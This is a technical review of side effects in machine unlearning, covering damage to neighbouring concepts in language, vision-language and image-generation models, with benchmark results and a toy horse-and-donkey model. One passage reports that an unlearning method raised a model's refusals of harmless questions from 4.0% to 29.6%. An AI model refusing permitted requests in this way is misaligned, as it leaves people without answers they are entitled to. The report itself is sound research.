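# Side effects of machine unlearning: damage to related concepts and the principle of minimal intervention

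## What unlearning changes, and what counts as a side effect

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model to remove chosen data, knowledge or a concept while preserving everything else. In practice, the edit often damages other things the model should keep. A language model that has lost dangerous biology knowledge may answer ordinary virology questions worse, and an image generator that can no longer draw horses may draw donkeys poorly. Virology and donkeys are neighbouring concepts, meaning concepts the model should keep that are close to the removed target in meaning, appearance or internal representation. Collateral damage is any loss of knowledge or ability that the edit was not meant to cause.

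Machine unlearning was first meant to help comply with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian act let people demand the deletion of their data, some of which a model may have memorised. Another purpose is to protect copyright. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of models that reproduce text from the Harry Potter novels. A more recent purpose is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It also proposed removing such knowledge from models, so that a user who tricks a model into answering still gets no useful information.

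The goal of a deletion request can be defined exactly. The forget set F is the part of the training data D whose influence must be removed, and the retain set R is the rest. The retrained model is the result of training from scratch on R alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a procedure whose output has the same probability distribution as the retrained model, and approximate unlearning as one whose output lies within a set distance of it. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so nearly all practical methods edit the existing model to try to get close to the retrained one.

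Hazardous knowledge does not fit this definition well, because nobody can list all the documents that F should contain. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. That is a policy decision, and it also determines which losses count as side effects. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset, but most of the literature also uses it for removing hazardous knowledge.

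### The basic procedures

Most methods minimise the sum of a forget loss on F and a retain loss on R with an adjustable weight λ. They differ mainly in the forget loss. Below, p is the probability the model being edited gives to the training answer for a question, and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it.

Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the training answer. Gradient ascent instead minimises the average of log p on the forget set, which makes the learned answers less likely. Because log p has no lower limit, this can continue indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues show for a simple classifier that the gradient from an example stays roughly constant in size even after the model gets the example wrong, so the weights keep changing at a steady rate. In their language-model experiments, general performance soon fell to zero and the output became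 gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set R to offset the effects of unlearning the forget set F. It minimises the average log p on F minus λ times the average log p on R, so each step unlearns a batch from F and trains on a batch from R.

Random labelling, a method from image classification, keeps the ordinary loss but replaces the true class of each forget image with a randomly drawn class ỹ, so the model trains to minimise −log p(ỹ). A related method trains language models to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set.

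Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the gradient-ascent loss with one that cannot fall below zero. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers by dropping the preferred answer. The resulting forget loss is (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), averaged over F. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β), a factor that equals 1 at the start and shrinks as forgetting proceeds. With β = 1, the factor is about 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

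Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to NPO's use of p₀, the answer's probability under the original model. They argue that NPO pushes every answer far below p₀, and so puts effort into answers the original model barely knew, which need little unlearning. Their variant, SimNPO, removes the original model from the forget loss and corrects for the answer's length |y|. In its basic setting, it minimises (2/β)·log(1 + p^(β/|y|)), where p is the answer's probability under the model being trained.

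Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on activations, the intermediate values a network computes. Li and colleagues fix a random direction u and a scale c. For each token of hazardous text, the forget loss is ‖h − c·u‖², where h is the activation at a chosen layer. Training therefore moves h towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot use. For each token of harmless text, the retain loss is ‖h − h₀‖², where h₀ is the original model's activation. They update the weights of only three layers.

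Tests of the output-based methods on the TOFU benchmark show that a single utility score can hide a heavy loss of knowledge close to the target. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, trained models on 20 questions and answers about each, and set the task of forgetting some authors while keeping the others. Their "model utility" score combines nine measurements on retained authors, real authors and general world facts. When Fan and colleagues removed 5% of the authors from a 7-billion-parameter model, utility fell from 0.62 to 0.00 under gradient ascent, 0.56 under gradient difference, 0.57 under NPO and 0.58 under SimNPO. Under the last three methods, utility fell only slightly, but the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for *retained* invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.42, 0.47 and 0.54, while the same measure for world facts stayed close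 to 0.91.

Newer work uses these methods as baselines. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) uses a single step that accounts for the curvature of the loss, and reports closer agreement with the retrained model than SimNPO achieves when the model must forget 10% of the authors.

### Two yardsticks

RMU shows why it is hard to say what an edit has damaged. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, it lowered accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, by only one point. But accuracy on the exam's virology and computer-security questions fell steeply, which Li and colleagues count as unlearning too much.

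Some side effects are changes in behaviour rather than losses of knowledge. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction in an RMU-style edit with one associated with true statements. Accuracy on hazardous questions still fell sharply, and the score on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 55.0 to 62.3. Removing the component along that direction instead lowered the score to 40.0. They found similar shifts in sentiment and in how readily the model refuses requests. An evaluation that tests only for missing knowledge would not detect these changes.

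Identifying a side effect requires comparing the edited model with a reference model. The obvious reference is the original model, in which case any change outside the edit's target counts as a side effect. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, note that earlier work measured damage to related facts and concepts this way. They instead compare the edited model with one retrained without the deleted data, to exclude changes that deleting the data would have caused anyway.

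A toy model with three weights shows the difference exactly: s is for features that horses and donkeys share, h for features of horses only, and d for features of donkeys only. A horse picture scores s + h and a donkey picture s + d. The training data are one picture of each, both with a target score of 12. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors and the squared weights, where the squared weights are a common penalty that keeps weights small. The solution is s = 6, h = 3, d = 3, so both pictures score 9. Retraining without the horse picture gives s = 4, h = 0, d = 4. The horse picture's score falls to 4, and the donkey picture's score also falls, from 9 to 8, because the horse picture had been helping to train the shared weight.

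We can also unlearn the horse by editing the original model until the horse picture scores 4. One way is to lower h from 3 to −2 and change nothing else. The donkey stays at 9, so there is no side effect relative to the original model. But its score is one point higher than in the retrained model, because it still reflects the deleted picture. Gradient ascent instead lowers both s and h by 2.5, because a horse picture uses them equally, and the donkey drops to 6.5. That is 2.5 points below its score in the original model but only 1.5 below its score in the retrained one, since retraining also lowers the donkey's score by one point.

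In real models, the retrained model can also score higher than the original on retained material. Fan and colleagues report scores for both models on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or books from language models. On the news task, the original and retrained models score about the same on retained material, at 54.31 and 53.79. On the books task, the original scores 67.01 and the retrained model 74.50. SimNPO scores 48.27 on books, a loss of about 19 points compared with the original model or about 26 compared with the retrained one.

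When the aim is deletion, the retrained model is the more principled standard, but it can require the model to lose general skills too. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. If retraining without those solutions would leave the model worse at mathematics in general, then unlearning them should do the same, and that loss doesn't count as a side effect.

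The retrained model is also an awkward standard. Someone has to train it, which is what unlearning is meant to avoid, so researchers do this on small models and benchmarks. Retraining also doesn't produce a unique model. Maini and colleagues point out that two runs with different random seeds assign different probabilities to the same answers, so they compare whole distributions of scores with a statistical test. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) addresses a deeper version of the problem. A large network can fit the retained data perfectly in many different ways, so the paper defines the target as the simplest model that fits.

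Benchmarks mix comparisons with a retrained model and comparisons with the original model. TOFU scores forgetting against a retrained model but reports retention as plain utility. WMDP has no retrained reference, and the original model seems the right standard there anyway, because someone removing weapons knowledge wants the model to stay as good at general biology as it was, regardless of how retraining would have affected it. A claim that a method has "no side effects" means little unless the reader knows which comparison was used.

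### Minimal intervention and its three readings

Many methods that try to limit collateral damage follow the design rule that an unlearning edit should change no more of the model than forgetting requires. "Minimal intervention" is a convenient label for this rule, which has no agreed name or standard statement. Its various formulations are not all equivalent.

Some researchers want to change few weights. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a saliency mask, a list of the weights that may change, to avoid updating the whole model. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumption behind such methods, which is that knowledge stored elsewhere should survive if the update stays inside the region that stores the target.

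Others aim to keep changes to weights or activations *small*, however many of them change. RMU's retain loss does this for activations by penalising the distance between new and old activations on harmless text. For weights, the corresponding quantity is the distance from the original model. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks this distance and finds that it grows faster when concepts are removed one after another than when they are removed all at once, even with the same total number of training steps.

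A third reading concerns only *behaviour*. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) aims for "just enough changes" to make unwanted concepts unrecognisable. It penalises any change to the final images for neutral concepts, but not changes to the intermediate steps of generation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) says that, ideally, a classifier's output would change on every input that shows the target concept and stay identical on all others.

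The horse-and-donkey model shows how much these can differ. Each edit below starts from s = 6, h = 3, d = 3 and lowers the horse's score from 9 to 4. Distance is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights.

| Edit | Change in s, h, d | Weights changed | Distance moved | Donkey's score (was 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse weight only | 0, −5, 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 9 |
| Shared weight only | −5, 0, 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 4 |
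| Gradient ascent | −2.5, −2.5, 0 | 2 | 3.54 | 6.5 |
| All three weights | −4, −1, +4 | 3 | 5.74 | 9 |

Gradient ascent reaches the goal with the smallest overall change to the weights, but that change includes the shared weight, so the donkey's score still falls by 2.5 points. Changing a single weight can do no harm or severe harm, depending on which weight it is. The edit that changes every weight, and makes the largest overall change, leaves the donkey's score the same because the rise in d offsets the fall in s.

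In large networks, too, changes in weights correspond only loosely to changes in behavior. Lee and colleagues confined what a language model learned from the forget set to a known tenth of certain weight vectors. They then found that changing a different tenth could work about as well as changing the original tenth for reproducing the layer outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tested blends of the original and edited weights in image generators. For many concepts, the pictures looked the same over a wide range of blends until the target abruptly vanished at some threshold, so distance in weight space was a poor guide to what the model would draw.

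*BARRIER* (2026) builds a method on this separation. It argues that restricting the update to selected weights protects other concepts only indirectly and makes the edits too conservative. Its method instead preserves a layer's response across whole regions of activations that belong to other concepts, and lets the weights change as much as erasure requires.

Of the three readings, only the behavioural one describes what a user of the model would notice. The other two are means to that end, and whether they work is an empirical question about how a given network stores neighbouring concepts. However, papers that use the behavioural reading usually measure change from the original model, not from a retrained one. In the toy example, an edit that satisfies this reading perfectly leaves the donkey at 9, while the retrained model gives 8. That is a success if the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge,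 but if the goal is to honour a deletion request, the extra point is influence that should have been removed.

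## Damage to related knowledge in language and vision-language models

Most studies of collateral damage in language models compare the accuracy of the original and edited models on questions the edited model should still be able to answer. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions. After unlearning, accuracy may fall by a point or two on a broad exam and by far more on topics close to the removed one.

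### Damage at increasing distance from the removed topic

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) built RippleBench-Maker, a tool that generates test questions at graded distances from a removed topic. They applied it to the biology part of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, in four steps.

1. A language model assigns a topic to each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. A question about anthrax toxin, for example, gets the topic *Bacillus anthracis*.
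2. A search system compares the topic with every article in English Wikipedia, using vectors that represent the meaning of each text, and returns the 1,000 closest articles in order. An article's rank is its distance from the topic.
3. One language model extracts factual statements from each article, and another turns them into five multiple-choice questions.
4. The original and edited models answer the questions. At each distance, the researchers subtract the edited model's accuracy from the original's and average the result over all articles at that distance.

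The finished test has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. Rinberg and colleagues illustrate the distances with the topic "influenza B virus":

| Distance | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
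| Over 500 | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all eight lowered accuracy at distance 1. Gradient difference and TAR, a method that trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, cut it by more than 25% relative to the original model. Their losses stayed large at every distance, even on articles unrelated to biology. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance grew. Representation rerouting and a variant of RMU with adversarial training, which both redirect activations, did less damage far from the target. Accuracy generally recovered with distance, but some loss was still visible past distance 50. On the influenza list, the common cold viruses appear by that distance.

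A narrow ripple may mean only that a method has removed little knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues also tested eight versions of each model saved at successive stages of unlearning, and the methods that removed more knowledge at distance 1 tended to remove more at distances 50 and 500 too. The stopping point also matters, because accuracy fell steadily from stage to stage with RMU but dropped early and then partly recovered with ELM and gradient difference.

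The distances are rough. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the one ranked 400th may still be closely related, while the one ranked 50th from "Hadza people of Tanzania" may be off the subject. An article can also be close to one hazardous topic and far from another, and the researchers count it at both distances. Some of the apparent long-range damage may therefore be damage to close neighbours of a different hazardous topic.

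The same test suggests that the methods also remove too little. Accuracy at distance 1 stayed much higher than accuracy on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. The gap may also arise because questions written from Wikipedia are easier than WMDP's.

### How a flat exam score can hide the loss

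MMLU, the broad academic exam that most studies use to check for side effects, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, or about 246 per subject. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions in every subject correctly, and unlearning then lowers its accuracy to 30% in one average-sized subject without affecting the other 56. The model loses about 98 correct answers, so its overall score falls from 70.0% to 69.3%. Most readers would call that no change, although in that subject the model now does only slightly better than guessing, which would score 25%.

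RMU lowered the model Zephyr's MMLU score by one point, which is about 140 fewer correct answers. If all of these were in one average-sized subject, accuracy in that subject would have dropped by 57 points.

### Hazardous topics that border on ordinary science

Some questions belong to both the forget set and the retain set. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential weapon. Earlier benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because their forget and retain questions come from quite different material. BLUR introduces overlap in two simple ways.

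One test puts two questions in the same prompt. Hu and colleagues followed each hazardous WMDP question with a harmless one from a college subject such as astronomy or mathematics, then measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared in the edited model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across five unlearning methods, the score was between 0.19 and 0.33 when the harmless question stood alone, and between 0.03 and 0.10 when it followed a hazardous one. In similar tests on Harry Potter and on famous people, the score fell by half or more.

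Part of this fall may come from the format, since the original model may also word its answer differently when it gets two questions at once. The researchers don't report the same score for that model. In one of their examples, the harmless question asks for Euler's theorem in number theory, and the original model states the theorem quite differently with and without the other question. But the format can't explain everything, because in the same example an edited model gave a damaged but recognisable answer to the harmless question alone, and no usable answer when that question followed one about cloning part of a norovirus.

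The other change is to MMLU, where Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with a term common in the forget data. An algebra question, for instance, gained the option "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. For four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, accuracy changed by less than two points, but under RMU it fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. A single hazardous term is probably enough to trigger the meaningless activations that RMU trains into the model, which then disrupt its processing of the rest of the question. Standard MMLU questions rarely contain such terms, so the usual score barely reflects this effect.

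In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested whether a model can unlearn the harmful uses of a concept but keep the benign ones. They paired 2,583 harmful responses with benign responses about the same concept, covering 68 concepts such as encryption, surveillance and chemical synthesis. They fine-tuned each model on both sets of responses, then made it unlearn the harmful set. Another language model graded the answers for helpfulness on benign questions and harmfulness on harmful ones. The difference between the two grades measures how well the model separates the uses.

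Kale and Harris also trained versions of two of their models on only the benign half of the data, and these serve as the retrained models. The Llama-3.1-8B version scored 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmfulness, a separation of 0.62. RMU, the best of the four unlearning methods on Llama, scored 0.52 and 0.21, a separation of only 0.31. About half of the shortfall comes from lost helpfulness (0.15) and half from remaining harmfulness (0.16). Gradient ascent did much more damage, lowering helpfulness from 0.52 to 0.08 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model even though the procedure also trained on the benign answers.

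The quality of separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. "Automation" was among the three worst-separated concepts for all four methods on Llama, but among the three best for three of them on the small Qwen model. A developer therefore can't assume that a concept that separates cleanly in one model will do so in another. These results may also somewhat overstate how well unlearning works. An older model wrote the harmful responses and a newer one wrote the benign responses, so differences in style could partly have helped the methods distinguish them.

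*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) used the ConceptGuard pairs to test a method that confines weight changes to directions the model hardly uses for benign questions. Ronchetti applied the method to computer-security knowledge in four models of three to four billion parameters. In every configuration, the edited models gave passing answers to at least 99.4% of 519 held-out benign questions.

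That number is a poor measure of damage to neighbouring knowledge, because a model passes whenever it answers instead of refusing, even if the answer is wrong. The original models already passed on at least 99.6% of the questions. Ronchetti reports a control without the restriction for only one model, and that control also lost nothing on this measure.

With the method's main setting, the Granite model's MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 32.3%, even though it still passed 99.8% of the benign questions. Its accuracy on hazardous security questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%. The Qwen model lost only about one point on MMLU, but its accuracy on hazardous questions also barely changed, from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti acknowledges that hazardous accuracy never fell substantially without a fall in MMLU. The method did change Qwen's behaviour, making it refuse more harmful requests while still answering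 benign ones.

### People and characters in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and developers may want them to stop identifying a particular person or character. In *SGPVT*, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects a model's knowledge of related people and characters. They asked GPT-4 for concepts directly connected to each target, such as Melania Trump for Donald Trump, and collected 100 pictures of each. They kept only the concepts that the base model recognised in at least half of its pictures.

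The table shows their results for NPO on two sizes of the model LLaVA-1.5. "Related" is the percentage of correct answers about related concepts, and "general" is the score on standard visual question-answering tests.

| Removed concept | Related, 7B model | General, 7B model | Related, 13B model | General, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 93.1 → 20.8 | 58.2 → 57.4 | 91.9 → 64.9 | 62.3 → 60.5 |
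| Taylor Swift | 97.8 → 33.9 | 58.2 → 57.2 | 45.7 → 38.9 | 62.3 → 60.2 |
| Joe Biden | 98.5 → 54.6 | 58.2 → 55.2 | 99.5 → 51.8 | 62.3 → 57.8 |
| Schnauzer (dog breed) | 82.1 → 59.7 | 58.2 → 57.9 | 72.0 → 49.6 | 62.3 → 60.1 |
| Naruto Uzumaki | 40.6 → 13.7 | 58.2 → 57.3 | 33.7 → 23.4 | 62.3 → 61.1 |
| Harry Potter | 97.9 → 14.9 | 58.2 → 56.6 | 84.6 → 60.9 | 62.3 → 59.7 |

Removing knowledge of Harry Potter from the smaller model lowered its score on related concepts by 83 points, but its score on the general tests by less than two. The larger model lost 24 points on related concepts. Model size doesn't reliably predict the damage, though, since removing knowledge of Joe Biden harmed the two models about equally.

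Li and colleagues found that visual similarity to a removed concept predicts which other concepts lose accuracy. They measured similarity using CLIP, a model that converts images into vectors, and took the cosine of the angle between two concepts' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. After removing Joe Biden, they tested seven other concepts, from Hello Kitty to Nancy Pelosi, whose similarities to Biden ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Accuracy fell smoothly as similarity rose. The sample is small, with seven concepts and one target, but Dolgova and Stich show mathematically that damage is localised in simple regression models, and a separate experiment also supports the finding.

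*AUVIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used gradient ascent to make LLaVA-1.5 forget Donald Trump. The model's recognition of Trump fell from 93% to 3%, but its recognition of Joe Biden also fell to 11% and of Boris Johnson to 23%. The model still easily identified Taylor Swift, and its recognition of Hello Kitty was almost unchanged.

Removing the last traces of a target can do the most damage to related concepts. Li and colleagues tested different numbers of training steps with their own method, which protects related concepts by preserving the model's answers on altered versions of the target's image data. After 15 steps, the model recognised the target in 12% of pictures and still scored 72% on related concepts. By 20 steps, it no longer recognised the target at all. At 30 steps, accuracy on related concepts was 0.5%, while the general score had fallen only to 47.9. Comparisons between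 methods are therefore hard to interpret unless the methods remove the target to the same degree.

Group photographs add a difficulty, because the model must withhold one person's name and still give the others. To build VCUBench, Chen and colleagues collected portraits and group photographs of public figures and discarded pictures that the original LLaVA-1.5 misidentified. The table gives their results for unlearning Trump. "Target forgotten" is the share of group photographs containing Trump in which the model failed to identify him, and "others retained" is the share of other people it still identified correctly.

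| Method | Target forgotten | Others retained | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 84.5% | 30.2% | 63.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty on changed outputs | 85.9% | 26.6% | 63.0 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 49.1% | 54.5% | 62.9 |
| AUVIC | 93.6% | 83.2% | 63.1 |

AUVIC, the researchers' own method, unlearns on images altered to evoke the target as strongly as possible, and trains the model to keep recognising the most similar people. Averaged over six targets, it retained recognition of 75% of the other people, compared with 30% for gradient ascent. The score on illustrated science questions is nearly identical for all four methods, so it cannot be used to tell which ones have destroyed the model's recognition of other people.

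The penalty on changed outputs didn't help either, leaving slightly fewer people recognisable than plain gradient ascent did. In one group photograph, the original model named both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. After gradient ascent, it named neither and guessed that one of them was a musician. After AUVIC, it named Biden and described Trump as a man with blonde hair.

### When the spread is useful

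Someone removing harmful knowledge may want forgetting to spread beyond the forget set, because no set can include every harmful request. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) found that gradient ascent on a set of harmful prompts also reduced harmful answers to prompts outside the set.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, studied this effect more systematically in Llama and Mistral models. They unlearned the answers to 100 harmful questions and tested the models on 100 different ones. After unlearning, attempts to bypass the models' safeguards produced harmful answers to less than 10% of the new questions, down from more than 70%. They attribute the drop to similarities in how the model represents harmful answers on different subjects, and to the phrases and practical steps these answers share. The same kind of overlap causes collateral damage, but here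 the developer also wants to remove the related knowledge.

The spread had a cost that MMLU scores again did not reflect. Under one NPO-based method, Llama's MMLU score went from 67.8 to 67.4, but it refused 29.6% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.0%. This looks more like an increased tendency to refuse than a loss of knowledge, because the model still gave detailed, useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions about related subjects. Another method, which redirects activations, raised refusals of harmless questions to only 5.2% and gave similar protection against most of the harmful requests.

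Later work casts doubt on how far useful forgetting spreads. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that conventional methods often fail to generalise to harmful questions missing from the forget set, and instead proposes forgetting everything except a chosen set of abilities. Zhang and colleagues had already found that the spreading effect was strong for instructions with well-defined steps but weaker for harms such as biased answers, which don't depend on any particular piece of knowledge.

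## Damage to related concepts in image generators

Image generators also lose related concepts, but the damage is harder to score than a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. After a model unlearns "horse", a request for a donkey may produce a different animal, or a donkey with misaligned legs. An automatic test that looks only for a donkey may count the misaligned one as a success.

### How concept erasure works

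Most research on erasing concepts from image generators uses Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model first released in 2022. It turns a prompt into a picture in four steps.

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, roughly one per word.
2. The model starts from random noise in a compressed representation of an image.
3. A network estimates the noise, and the model removes part of it. This repeats many times. In the network's cross-attention layers, each region of the image assigns a weight to every word of the prompt and takes in more information from the words with larger weights. The region that becomes a horse relies mainly on the vector for "horse".
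4. A decoder converts the result into pixels.

Many erasure methods redirect the unwanted concept to a substitute, such as an empty prompt or a more general term. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write down the objective these methods share. Let ε(c) be the noise that the original network predicts for prompt c, and ε′(c) the edited network's prediction for the same noisy image. To erase "horse", training minimises

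‖ε′(horse) − ε(substitute)‖² + ‖ε′(neutral) − ε(neutral)‖².

The first term makes the model respond to "horse" as it used to respond to the substitute, and the second keeps its response to a neutral prompt the same. Neither term preserves its response to a related concept such as "donkey".

ESD fine-tunes the network's weights. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that the text vector for "horse" produces the output for a substitute concept while other listed concepts keep their old outputs. MACE combines a similar calculation with small trained modules, and Receler adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers. AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the concept back. Related words tend to have similar text vectors, so a change that redirects "horse" can easily redirect "donkey" too.

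The choice of substitute affects the amount of damage. Bui and colleagues tested 25 concepts in five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images of every concept, and counted how often a classifier placed the right label among its top five guesses. When they redirected the English springer, a dog breed, to an empty prompt, accuracy fell sharply for the other breeds but barely changed for most concepts in the other groups. The exceptions were bell cotes and oboes, which the original model drew recognisably only about 60% of the time. These got worse whichever concept the researchers erased.

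Unrelated substitutes did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A synonym did the least damage but was also the least effective at removing the target. Using a close relative worked best, such as substituting the Clumber spaniel for the English springer.

### Which concepts suffer

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, a test with more than 100 concepts. A language model proposed related concepts, and people removed any that image generators couldn't draw well. The benchmark covers four kinds of relation:

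- visually similar objects, such as a horse and a mule, donkey, llama or tapir
- artists with similar styles, such as Monet and Pissarro
- members of the same category, such as a goldfish and a guppy
- things that people name in pairs, such as lock and key or sun and moon.

The researchers erased each target from Stable Diffusion with five methods, using an empty prompt wherever a method needed a substitute. They then generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept and used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to check whether each image showed the requested concept. The table gives the percentage of images that passed. The first column of numbers is for the erased objects, where lower is better.

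| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

UCE seems to do the least harm, but it also removes the least when erasing objects, since CLIP still detects the erased object in 42% of images. Artists allow a fairer comparison because UCE and MACE left the erased style recognisable about equally often, in 21% and 20% of images. UCE preserved similar artists better, at 61% against 49% for MACE. Losses within a category could be larger. Under Receler, accuracy on concepts such as the guppy fell from 92% to 37%.

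Damage varied widely among related concepts, which the averages don't show. Erasing "goat" with UCE reduced the share of recognisable sheep images from 99% to 37%, but the share for bighorn sheep only from 99% to 96%. Erasing "cat" with Receler reduced the share for tigers from 100% to 27% and for lynxes from 94% to 12%. Images of two unrelated controls, houses and hot-air balloons, stayed 100% recognisable under all five methods.

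A second benchmark showed much broader losses. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) combined each of 79 everyday objects with up to three attributes (size, colour and material). This gave 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They tested UCE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and two other methods, RECE and SPM, generating four images per prompt.

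CLIP detected the requested object in 92% of the original model's images. After editing, it detected objects that should have been kept in 67% of images under UCE and 53–58% under the other five methods. The methods tested on later versions of Stable Diffusion gave similar results. Accuracy was lowest for prompts whose text vectors were closest to the target's and for prompts that differed from the target in the fewest attributes. For example, after the researchers erased "cup", the share of recognisable wine glasses fell from 91% to 41–47%, depending on the method.

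Unlike the EraseBench figures, these averages include unrelated objects, so they are hard to reconcile with the scores for houses and balloons, which stay at 100%. The prompts may explain part of the difference. A house is easy to draw, while a small red wooden car is an unusual request, and Bui and colleagues found that concepts the model already draws unreliably are the most fragile. Some targets in the second benchmark also include an attribute. When Saha and colleagues erased "blue couch", the model lost the ability to draw a blue chair with every method they illustrate. But shared words can't explain all of the damage, because erasing "large bed" also made the models struggle to draw a red clock.

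### Attributes that leak to other objects

Saha and colleagues also tested whether an erased object's attributes move to another object in the same picture. They prompted the model for the erased object with an attribute, followed by an object it should keep, for example a wooden bench and a bird. In one example, the edited model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird.

Image generators sometimes put an attribute on the wrong object even without erasure. CLIP detected this error in 35% of the original model's images. The figure rose to 52% after erasure with UCE and to between 57% and 61% with the other methods. The researchers checked these results with three question-answering models, which gave similar numbers.

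Maps of the cross-attention weights suggest how this happens. In the original model, the word "wooden" mainly influences the region that becomes the bench, but in the edited model it mainly influences the bird. Erasure has removed the object, but the vector for "wooden" remains in the prompt and can still affect the picture.

Saha and colleagues' comparison of methods doesn't show the trade-off they describe between effective erasure and leakage. SPM left the erased object with its attribute in 33% of images, the most of any method, and also had the most leakage. RECE left it in 24% and had less leakage than SPM.

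Sizes leaked more than colours or materials. This result is less convincing than the wooden bird example, because when one of two objects disappears, the other may fill more of the picture, and a classifier may then label it as large.

### Whether similarity predicts the damage

EraseBench tests concepts that seem likely to suffer, so it can't show how well similarity predicts damage in general. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, tested every pair of concepts in a set instead. They define the interference from concept A to concept B as

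quality of B before erasing A − quality of B after erasing A,

averaged over several images. "Quality" can be any score of how well the model draws B, such as CLIP's measure of the match between picture and prompt. With such a score, a positive value means damage. Averaging over all B gives the interference that A causes, and averaging over all A gives the interference that B receives.

They applied this to 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes, using three unlearning methods: UCE; SPARE, which trains the model to draw a substitute; and MUNBa, which uses bargaining theory to balance forgetting against retention. Erasing each concept with each method produced 900 edited models. Each model then drew all 100 concepts in the erased concept's category four times, for a total of 360,000 images. For SPARE, they chose distant substitutes, such as a cat for a dog breed or a child for an adult,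 to make interference easier to see, so the amount of damage from SPARE doesn't represent normal use.

The researchers compared interference with four measures of similarity, based on the text vectors of the names, the features of the pictures, the activations in the cross-attention layers, and the annotated attributes that the concepts share. No measure predicted interference well across all three sets and all three methods. Even for scenes erased with SPARE, one of the more predictable cases, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.28, so similarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in interference. A regression that combined several measures did no better than the best single measure.

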